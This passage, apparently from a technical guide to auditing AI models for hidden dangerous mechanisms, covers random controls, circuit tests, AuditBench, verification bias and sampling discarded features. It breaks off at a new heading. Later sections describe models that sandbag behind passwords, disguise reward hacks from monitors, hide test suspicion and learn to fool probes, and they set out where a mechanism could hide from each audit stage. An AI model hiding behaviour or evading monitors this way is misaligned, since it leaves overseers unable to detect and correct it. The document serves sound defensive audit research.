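| Check | Supports the candidate | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts | Flaws rise from 4% to 31% on new coding tasks | Flaws rise only on the screen's prompts |
| Several strengths | Flaws rise steadily while the code still runs | Flaws appear only once the code stops running |
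| Random directions of equal size | None of 99 has as large an effect | Several have a similar effect |
| Unmodified copy of the model | The feature is inactive there on the same prompts | The feature is equally active in both |
| Unrelated behaviors | Arithmetic and translation don't change | Everything gets worse |

Confirmation requires fresh prompts because candidates selected for strong effects tend to show weaker ones when retested (the winner's curse). The range of steering strengths should start low. During the audit of Opus 4.6, steering at a tenth of the average activation size generally kept the model coherent. A sensible upper limit is the highest value the feature reaches on ordinary text, because an effect that appears only above it is weak evidence about normal use. Testing unrelated behaviors serves as a counter-screen for directions that simply damage the model.

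Random directions also provide a p-value. If the examiner tries $B$ of them and $r$ have an effect at least as large as the candidate's,

$$p = \frac{1+r}{B+1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such a test is valid with any number of random directions, but the number limits how small the p-value can be. For a single candidate, 20 random directions are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. For 100 candidates, a Bonferroni correction at 5% requires a p-value of 0.0005, which takes at least 1,999 random directions. Controlling the false discovery rate at 10% can require far fewer. If 20 of the 100 candidates beat every random direction, 49 random directions are enough to report all 20. Candidates from the same layer can share random directions if the examiner steers with all of them at the same strength.

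Steering may make an unmodified copy of the model write insecure code too, just as the toxic persona feature made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave. Steering can therefore show that the direction is able to cause insecure code, but not that it does so in the suspect model unprompted. The evidence would be stronger if the feature became active in the suspect model without steering, stayed inactive in the copy, and the suspect model's code had fewer flaws when the examiner suppressed the feature.

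### What an analysis finds when there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time ran thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after setting its weights at random. The researchers gave it 300 movie reviews and checked whether its activations distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. Some correlations looked significant without a correction for multiple comparisons. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, although the network had learned nothing.

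A correction for multiple comparisons removes such correlations, but it doesn't fix the problem with probes. Even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn to read it. The right baseline for a probe on a trained model is therefore the same probe on a random network, rather than chance accuracy.

Some methods do pass this test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the individual numbers of a model's activations. In untrained versions of three models, the same search found none of 175 features in two and 11 in the third, which suggests a false-positive rate of up to about 6%.

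An untrained network is still an easy control to beat, because it lacks everything the suspect model learned in training. More specific controls remove only one thing the claim depends on. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests claims about how models explain their own answers, uses two such controls. In one, the researchers shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. If the result still appears, the procedure itself is producing it.

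The other control uses random directions that match the way the model's activations vary. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose ten directions out of 4,096 account for most of the variation. A direction chosen completely at random has on average only 0.24% of its squared length within those ten, so it may barely disturb anything the model uses. A candidate could beat thousands of such directions merely because it points where activations vary most, but it would not have that advantage over matched directions.

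Published studies often use too few random controls for an audit. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) compares each removal with the average of ten random removals of the same size. The average is a reasonable baseline for the typical effect, but even a candidate that beat all ten would have a p-value of 0.09.

A control can also show that a finding is real but its explanation is wrong. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect whether a model had gone through a round of fine-tuning. The change was 15.9 standard deviations beyond ordinary variation between training runs. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder's 32,768 learned directions with random ones, it was 16.4. The fine-tuning had changed the model, but detecting the change was no evidence that the learned features meant anything. The researchers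 tried only one set of random directions, though an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is partly useful to auditors, since a screen that works with random directions doesn't require training an autoencoder.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders with some of their parameters frozen scored 0.87 on a test of how well their features could be explained, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high explainability score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. The result doesn't show that training is useless, because the rest of each autoencoder was still trained.

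### Formal tests for circuits

Random controls became part of formal hypothesis tests for circuits in the work of Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treat a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, and test three properties that an ideal circuit would have:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit alone does the task as well as the full model. On a random input, each should outperform the other about half the time, and the test tolerates anything between 40 and 60%.
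- **Independence.** After the circuit's removal, the performance of the rest of the model bears no relation to that of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Every connection matters. The test adds a random path to the circuit, measures the effect of removing one of the new connections, and uses many such measurements to show what an irrelevant connection looks like.

The researchers applied the tests to two circuits deliberately built into small models and to four that others had discovered in trained models.

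| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated phrase | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Who received an object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits are well-known results in GPT-2, and failing these tests doesn't make them spurious. In a more flexible test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones. To pass at their settings, a circuit had to reproduce the model's behavior better than at least 96 of them. Both GPT-2 circuits did significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. They failed the minimality test because they contained unnecessary parts. The researchers could remove about half the connections from the year circuit, and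 a fifth from the other, with little loss.

The flexible tests, in which weak data counts against the candidate, are safer for an auditor than the equivalence and independence tests. A circuit passes an equivalence or independence test when the data show no significant difference or relationship, so less data makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

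They also found that removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they replaced the removed parts with activations from an altered prompt. The anomaly disappeared when they used zeros instead. An examiner should therefore try more than one replacement before concluding that a candidate is necessary.

### How much the answer depends on prompts and settings

A circuit can pass such tests and still be only one of several that a search might have returned. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much circuits change when the prompts or settings vary, using GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three simple language tasks.

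In GPT-2, the effect of patching a connection varied even between individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was about half the average when the effect was measured exactly, and often larger than the average when it was estimated with attribution patching.

The researchers compared whole circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When they redrew the prompts at random from the same set, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, the index averaged 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections share about 14. When they paraphrased the prompts, the index averaged 0.80, or about 18 shared connections. A few influential prompts may therefore determine which borderline connections are included in the circuit.

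Changing the method had a larger effect. On the year task in one Llama model, six of seven combinations of settings produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20% of inputs. By that measure the six circuits were equally good, but one had 10 connections, another had 28, and the two shared only three.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redraws of the prompts. This is a useful minimum, but a search with a consistent bias would return the same wrong circuit every time and still pass. A circuit that fails may also have a stable core, since the index gives a marginal connection as much weight as an essential one.

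An auditor can rerun the search on 100 redraws and record how often each candidate reappears. A candidate that appears in 95 is a better target for a resource-intensive test than one that appears in 20, but an auditor shouldn't discard a candidate just because it appears rarely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that large networks often contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behavior. This makes it hard for a scientist to say which explanation is correct, but an auditor only has to show that a mechanism can cause harm. The auditor should still expect other mechanisms to exist, and should test the behavior again after removing the ones already found.

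### Descriptions of activations as leads

When the examiner doesn't yet know which behavior to measure, natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, can suggest one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them on early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

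The descriptions also include invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more reliable than those that appeared once. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but there is no equivalent check for claims about the model's beliefs.

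They faced this difficulty when the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined and said nothing about a test, but a description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Since the model's belief isn't observable, the researchers changed conditions that should affect it and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly:

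- They compared tests with real use. The descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced any. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model toward or away from the idea of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the measured suspicion rose or fell as expected.
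- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

This is good evidence that the descriptions track something like suspicion, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. The method sampled 50 random positions in each response and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. On the blackmail evaluation, it found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, because the sampled positions often missed the relevant sentences.

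Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so reading every position becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. The choice of layer also affects what an auditor finds. In the audit of a model that secretly exploited flaws in its own reward system, an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network revealed the root cause, but one trained two-thirds of the way through did not.

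In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's activations directly. As long as the autoencoders invent details, their descriptions are best treated as leads, which an auditor still needs to check with a test that doesn't rely on the descriptions.

### From evidence to a correct finding

Somebody also has to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. *AuditBench* measures this last step with 56 versions of a Llama model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and to deny it. For example, one version favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses matched the planted behavior.

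The researchers ran each of 13 tool configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
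| Choosing the opening words of the model's answers, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Their advantage came from a helper model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did about as well as with chat alone.

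The results depended heavily on how the researchers created the hidden behavior. Some models learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate clean answers or by using a stronger method that also penalized confessions.

| How the model learned its behavior | Training against confessing | Tools that read or steer activations, compared with chat alone | Best tool overall |
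|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 6.7 points better | 86.6% success |
| Documents | With penalties | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | About the same | Modest gain |
| Demonstrations | With penalties | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

The average success rate across tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest, where nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone. A tool developed only on models that learned from documents would look excellent and then fail on the others. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble most.

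Tools that revealed useful evidence often failed to help investigators, and *AuditBench* identifies three reasons. Investigators didn't use the tools enough, and never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Misleading output also distracted them, since models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. Investigators who had read the Petri summaries asked the model only about a third as many questions as those with chat alone.

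The remaining reason is that investigators often failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more and more cheerful as conversations went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigators reported that the model was a flatterer.

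This handover from tool to investigator is a stage of the audit with a sensitivity of its own:

$$S_{\text{finding}} = P(\text{evidence appears}) \times P(\text{correct finding} \mid \text{evidence appears}).$$

*AuditBench* allows a rough estimate of the second factor. For models that learned from documents, automatically prompted text continuation reliably revealed certain behaviors. Investigators who had the same technique without the automatic prompts found those behaviors in about 15% of runs. If the evidence was always within reach, the handover lost about 85% of it. Even a much better handover can lose many of the features that earlier stages found. In the million-feature example, three stages found 7.7 of the ten dangerous features on average, and an investigator who correctly explained half of them would report 3.8.

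Tests of the tools alone can hide this loss. In one of the quick tests *AuditBench* used during development, a judge who already knew the hidden behavior decided whether a tool's output pointed to it. This shows whether evidence is present, but a clue is much easier to recognize for someone who knows the answer.

When a tool helps detect some behaviors but distracts from others, an auditor can run separate investigations with and without it. Investigators with Petri summaries detected a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for those with chat alone. They detected a hidden concern about animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for those with chat alone. If the runs are independent, one investigation of each kind would detect the tendency to agree with mistakes 74% of the time and the animal welfare concern 97% of the time. Two investigations with chat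 alone would detect the tendency to agree only 46% of the time and the animal welfare concern almost always.

These figures may understate how well current investigators would do, because Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. But the scoring was also generous, because the investigator had ten guesses at each model's one planted behavior. Most of those guesses were probably wrong even in successful runs, and in a real audit someone would have to test all ten.

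An auditor can measure the handover from tools to investigators separately by giving investigators a mix of tool output from models with planted behaviors and from harmless models. The auditor then counts how many planted behaviors the investigators miss and how many behaviors they wrongly report in the harmless models.

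## Estimating what the screen discarded

Investigators examine only the features that pass the screen, so their work won't reveal a dangerous feature that the screen discarded. To find out how much the screen missed, an auditor has to test some of the discarded features or run the screen on cases with known answers.

### Why the flagged items give a false picture

If the confirmation stage tests only features that the screen flagged, every dangerous feature it finds will be one of those. The screen then appears to have a sensitivity of 100%, even if it missed most of the dangerous features. Statisticians call this verification bias, and it is common in medicine. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, the accurate test is often invasive or expensive, so doctors give it mainly to people whose first test was positive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test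 Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had this bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people are scanned for cancer and some of them then have a biopsy, which establishes whether they have it.

| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
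|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 biopsies in the second row represent 400 people. If one in eight of those people has cancer, the scan missed about 50 cancers and caught about 67, so its sensitivity is 57%. The false-positive rate also falls, from 42% to 9%.

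Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. For a model audit, let $N_F$ be the number of flagged items and $N_D$ the number of discards. Let $p_F$ and $p_D$ be the shares of each group that turn out to be dangerous when the auditor tests a sample. The estimated sensitivity is

$$\hat S = \frac{N_F\,p_F}{N_F\,p_F + N_D\,p_D}.$$

The formula assumes that nothing except the screen's result influenced which items got the accurate test. Doctors often break this assumption, for example by ordering a biopsy for someone with a normal scan but worrying symptoms. An auditor can satisfy it by choosing discards to test at random. The auditor should also test discards that look suspicious, but not add them to the random sample, because they would make the screen look worse than it is.

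Candidates and discards also need the same accurate test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers concluded that the other 74 had no clot because no evidence of one appeared later. Using a weaker test for the negative results makes a screen look better than it is. An auditor would make the same mistake by testing candidates at many steering strengths but discards at only one.

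### How much one extra miss matters

The corrected estimate can depend on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies in the example had found two cancers instead of five, the estimated sensitivity would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Even with five, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people with normal scans who have cancer runs from 4 to 27%. That uncertainty alone means the sensitivity could be from about 38 to 80%.

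Published studies have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers discuss a 2004 study that reported 100% sensitivity for a cervical cancer test after the correction. The study found no missed cases, and a single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening programs with 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease. About 10% of the people got the accurate test, mostly those with high scores on the screen. The researchers then estimated how often a sick person scores higher on the screen than a healthy one, correcting for this selection. The true figure was 75%, and a useless screen would get 50%. The corrected estimates averaged close to 75%, but those from individual programs typically ranged from 58% to 86%. A study that gave everyone the accurate test would need only about 100 people to be as precise.

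### What 3,000 clean re-tests prove

Dangerous features are probably much rarer than cancer was in those simulations. In the example of a model with a million features, the screen caught nine of the ten dangerous ones and left about 990,000 discards. Suppose the auditor re-tests 3,000 discards at random and finds nothing dangerous. If a share $q$ of the discards were dangerous, the chance of such a clean sample would be

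$$(1-q)^{3000} \approx e^{-3000q}.$$

The chance that all 3,000 tests come back clean falls to 5% when $3000q$ is about 3, so the auditor can be 95% confident that $q$ is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after $n$ clean tests is about $3/n$.

With a limit of 0.1%, the screen could have missed up to 990 of the 990,000 features it discarded. Since it caught nine, its sensitivity could be anywhere from below 1% to 100%. Larger samples lower the limit slowly.

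| Random discards re-tested, with none dangerous | Dangerous discards that could remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 990 |
| 30,000 | 97 |
| 300,000 | 8 |
| 770,000 | 1 |
| 940,500 | 0 |

A sample of 5% of the discards has a 5% chance of including any particular feature. To have a 95% chance of finding a single remaining dangerous feature, the auditor must therefore re-test 95% of the discards, so the screen saves almost no work.

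Finding one dangerous feature among the 3,000 would be just as hard to interpret, because it would represent 330 features in the full set of discards and lower the estimated sensitivity from 100% to less than 3%.

These calculations also assume that the re-test makes no mistakes. In the example, confirmation misses 5% of dangerous features, which raises the limit from 990 to about 1,040. False alarms matter much more. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the re-test would flag about 30 harmless features among the 3,000 it checks. An auditor who scaled that up to all the discards would report 9,900 dangerous ones when there is only one. Each flagged discard therefore needs a thorough investigation before it goes into the estimate.

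A sample of 3,000 is still a useful check for gross failures. If a programming error had made the screen discard 5,000 dangerous features, the sample would contain about 15 of them.

### Sampling where misses are likely

An auditor can find more of the missed dangerous features with the same number of re-tests by choosing more discards that scored just below the threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example with a threshold of 2.33, discards that scored between 1.28 and 2.33 make up 9% of all discards but include 83% of the missed dangerous features. Re-testing one of these is about nine times as likely to find a miss as re-testing a random discard.

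The estimate then has to weight each result by how many discards it represents. Suppose the auditor re-tests 2,000 of the 90,000 discards near the threshold and 1,000 of the other 900,000. Each re-tested feature in the first group represents 45 discards, and each one in the second represents 900. If the auditor finds two dangerous features near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 90 misses.

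However, the second group could still contain up to 2,700 dangerous features, even though all 1,000 re-tests there were clean. Concentrating re-tests near the threshold gives a better estimate of the near misses but a looser upper limit on the number of dangerous features elsewhere. This is a good trade if missed features score close to the threshold, but not if the screen's prompts never activated the dangerous mechanism, which would then score like a harmless feature.

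Cronin and Vickers' simulations show the danger of neglecting low scores. In one, 60% of people got the accurate test, but hardly anyone in the lowest-scoring 40% did, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. In another, only 10% got the accurate test, but the sample was spread fairly evenly over all scores, and the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. An auditor should therefore reserve part of the sample for discards with very low scores, even though most of those re-tests will find nothing.

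Another option is to put an upper bound on the size of the missed effects instead of their number, as the subset-patching diagnostic does for attribution patching. If each subset contains 1% of the discards, 3,000 runs would include every discard about 30 times, whereas 3,000 individual re-tests would leave 987,000 discards untested. The result might be that no discarded feature changes the behavior score by more than 0.4 on average. The number of smaller effects would still be unknown, but the bound may be enough if only a large effect could cause serious harm.

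### Behavior that happens more than once

Random re-tests work much better on transcripts, because the same misconduct can appear in many of them. If an auditor rechecks a random share $r$ of the unflagged transcripts and the behavior appears in $k$ of them, the chance of sampling it at least once is

$$1-(1-r)^k.$$

If 45 of the discarded transcripts show the behavior, a random 5% recheck has about a 90% chance ($1 - 0.95^{45}$) of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 40% with 10 affected transcripts and 5% with one. At a recheck rate of 1%, a 90% chance requires about 229 affected transcripts. On a service with a million conversations a day, rechecking 5% means reading about 50,000 a day, so the recheck usually has to be automated.

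The recheck can also fail to recognize the behavior in a transcript it samples. If it recognizes the behavior 80% of the time, the chance of detecting it in the example falls from 90% to 84%, provided the recheck's errors are independent.

The result also depends on whether the auditor samples transcripts or users. If all 45 transcripts come from one user, rechecking a random 5% of transcripts still gives a 90% chance of including at least one of the 45. Choosing a random 5% of users and reading all their transcripts gives only a 5% chance of including that user.

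The same arithmetic can help with features if a mechanism is spread across many of them. Suppose the screen discarded 300 features from one dangerous mechanism, and that testing any one of them would reveal it. A random sample of 3,000 discarded features would include at least one of the 300 about 60% of the time.

### Why published evaluations rarely reveal sensitivity

The other way to estimate misses is to measure the screen's sensitivity directly, but published test results seldom contain enough information to do so. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) use a theoretical model of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, to show why this matters.

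They place the tests on a scale of increasing danger and let $r(u)$ be the rate at which the tests detect an ability at level $u$. If an AI system has reached level $y_t$, which is above a danger threshold $y^*$, the chance that the tests fail to show that it has crossed the threshold is

$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

Suppose the threshold is 5, the system has reached 10, and the detection rate is 0.5 at every level. The exponent is −2.5, so the tests miss the crossing about 8% of the time. If the evaluators have too little money to develop good tests above level 6, and the detection rate there is only 0.1, the exponent becomes −0.9 and the tests miss the crossing 41% of the time, even though the system is equally dangerous.

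Using this formula requires knowing the rate $r(u)$. Bova and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to infer this rate from the published evaluations of Apollo Research and METR, two organizations that test AI models. Apollo reported how often models schemed, meaning they used deception to pursue goals their users didn't share. METR reported how often models completed software and research tasks. A low percentage in either report could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

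METR's standard errors describe only how much the result would vary with a different selection of similar tasks. If every task understates the model's ability, the estimate can be much too low even when the standard error is small. METR expected its results to be underestimates, partly because it had little time to improve the software that lets the model act as an agent.

Bova and colleagues therefore call for separate experiments to test each measurement's calibration. They also note that the miss rate may change as models become more capable, so an old calibration may not apply to a new model.

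### Estimating sensitivity from planted positives

Auditors can calibrate the screen with planted positives, which are dangerous mechanisms they deliberately put in test models. If the screen finds 18 of 20, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true sensitivity were 68%, the screen would find 18 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99%, the screen would find 18 or fewer only about 2% of the time.

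| Planted positives found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–94% |

If a screen catches all of about 60 planted positives, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%. To show a sensitivity of at least 99% with the same confidence, it must catch all of about 300.

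The auditor can then estimate how many natural mechanisms the screen missed. If the candidates include nine dangerous features and the screen's sensitivity is 90%, it probably missed one. Across the confidence interval for sensitivity, the estimate ranges from nearly zero to about four. This is far more informative than the 3,000 clean re-tests, which could not rule out 990 misses, and it takes only 20 test cases.

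The estimate is so much tighter because it assumes that natural mechanisms are as easy to find as planted ones. No number of planted positives can confirm that assumption. Using 200 cases instead of 20 narrows the interval, but it still describes only mechanisms like the planted ones. Even planted behaviors can differ greatly in how easy they are to find, since success rates in *AuditBench* depended heavily on the training method.

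An auditor should therefore plant mechanisms made in different ways and report the screen's sensitivity to each kind separately. Suppose the 20 planted positives come from four training methods, five from each, and both misses belong to the same method. The overall sensitivity is 90%, but for that method it is 60%, with a confidence interval from 15% to 95%. If natural mechanisms resemble that group, the overall figure greatly overstates the screen's sensitivity to them.

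Planting a mechanism can also make it easier to find. A screen that compares a model with an earlier copy may detect the extra training, regardless of what the model learned from it. One control is to use the same method to train in a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a weather report. If the screen flags this habit as readily as it flags the dangerous mechanisms, its success is weak evidence that it can detect danger.

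The auditor also needs to keep some planted positives out of the screen's development. If the auditor uses the same 20 cases to set the threshold and then to measure sensitivity, the sensitivity estimate will usually be too high. The reserved cases should go through every later stage, because the re-test can reject a planted mechanism that the screen flagged.

OpenAI uses red-teaming as one way to evaluate its monitoring system. Red-teaming can supply harder cases because the testers deliberately try to get past the monitors. The detection rate on these attacks will usually be lower than on ordinary misconduct, so it is a more cautious figure for planning.

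Incidents that people discover independently of the screen are closer to natural cases. If employees notice 30 bad transcripts on their own and the monitor had flagged all 30, the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 90% on its sensitivity to misconduct of that kind. But employees mostly notice obvious misconduct, which a monitor is also likely to catch. Random re-tests don't depend on anyone having noticed or imagined the problem, so an auditor has reason to run some even when the planted positives suggest that the screen misses very little.

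## Where an adversarial model could hide a mechanism

A dangerous mechanism can score low and be discarded because someone put it where the screen would score it low, or because training pushed it there. The estimates so far assume that dangerous mechanisms score low only by chance. When that assumption fails, sensitivity measured on planted positives is a poor guide to the chance of finding the mechanism.

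### Accident, concealment and training pressure

Accidental misses are the best documented. Attribution patching ranked an important GPT-2 attention head 27th instead of seventh, although nobody had tried to disguise it. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes similar gaps in a monitor for reward hacking during training. In a test on realistic hacks, the monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough for them to count as a severe problem. It missed one because it classified an attempt to misuse a tool as inefficient tool use.

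The best evidence on deliberate concealment by a trainer comes from a contest that the UK AI Security Institute staged with two partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning that they scored below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, and classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, while a team that guessed would have got two or three. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a single blue team and so few models can't give a detection rate, but the contest does show that a handful of people can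 defeat a serious audit.

Training pressure can have a similar effect unintentionally. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmfulness as a training signal. When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to score as harmless but kept helping with harmful requests. When the researchers kept refitting the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much rarer, and a newly trained probe still detected harmfulness about as well as in the original model. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also found that refitted probes recovered the concept in most settings. Training pressure therefore seems mainly to ruin the probe used in training. But refitting requires labeled examples of the behavior, which an auditor has only for behaviors someone has already thought of.

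There is much less evidence that a model would hide a mechanism on its own initiative. Anthropic believes its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide a coherent harmful goal across heavy use, and it would have expected warning signs if they had such a goal. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, whose abilities had improved more than usual over the previous release, and newer models are even more capable.

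### Cover at each stage

A mechanism can be missing from the list of features because it lies in the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, on synthetic data, autoencoders recover frequently active features better than rare ones, and the features behind a backdoor are likely to be rare. An autoencoder can miss these features and still score well on a measure researchers often use, the share of the activations' variance it captures, because a feature that is active on one input in a million contributes almost nothing to that variance.

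To be detected, a mechanism also has to be active while the screen is running. If one prompt in 10,000 activates it, a set of 44 prompts, the number used in the Llama and GPT-4o searches, has a 0.4% chance of including such a prompt. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. A mechanism that responds to signs of a test could stay inactive however many prompts the auditor tries. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article about Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral testing, interpretability tools found that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. The information such a mechanism would need is therefore sometimes present, though this doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

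Most screens score one component at a time, so they can miss an effect that many components share. In the bell-curve example, a feature with an average score of 3 passed the 1% threshold 75% of the time. If nine features shared that effect equally, each would average 0.33 and pass only 2.3% of the time. At least one would pass 19% of the time, but testing a single feature at the confirmation stage would measure only a ninth of the total effect. Patching groups of components can reveal a shared effect, but only if the auditor's group includes enough of the components that share it.

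Tests on planted positives may not expose this weakness. *AuditBench* warns that narrow training like its models received tends to change a small, readable part of a model's activations. Such models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behavior emerged more diffusely.

The confirmation stage can't make up for a gap that it shares with the screen. If both use prompts from the same template, a mechanism that those prompts don't activate will score zero in both stages.

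In the sandbagging contest, the blue team set aside good evidence against Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models. The team had trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive statements, and Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tests, a more consistent pattern than any other model showed. But the probes also reacted to double negatives in harmless models, and the team had trouble calibrating them. It relied instead on transcripts and on how much different prompts improved each model's results, and by those measures Cedar looked like an ordinary weaker model.

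The team concluded that only one of the five models, Cedar, should be deployed. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three harmless models, though it probably exaggerated these figures because the rules required at least 90% for a winning accusation. One of the three was a copy of the small model that the team used as its harmless reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Because the copy looked larger, the team expected it to perform better and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

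### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Suppose a screen and a confirmation test each have a sensitivity of 90%, so that together they find 81% of ordinary mechanisms. The screen's 90% could mean that it always flags nine tenths of mechanisms and never flags the rest. In that case, a trainer who knows the screen can always build a mechanism that it misses, whereas an accidental mechanism has a one in ten chance of being missed. The audit can then find the hidden mechanism only by running the confirmation test on a random sample of the candidates the screen discarded. If the auditor tests 5% of them, the chance of detection is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%.

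The table assumes a million features, of which the screen flags 1%.

| Share of discards tested at random | Ordinary mechanisms found | Mechanisms in the blind spot found | Confirmations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 81.5% | 4.5% | 59,500 |
| 20% | 82.8% | 18% | 208,000 |

Judged by ordinary mechanisms, random tests look like a waste, since 49,500 extra confirmations add half a percentage point.

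Anthropic's test of its training monitor shows a similar gap between average and worst-case performance. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts to disguise each hack and could see the monitor's reasoning, the monitor scored about 40% of the tested hacks below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers this setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against the monitor.

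### Random selection as an inspection game

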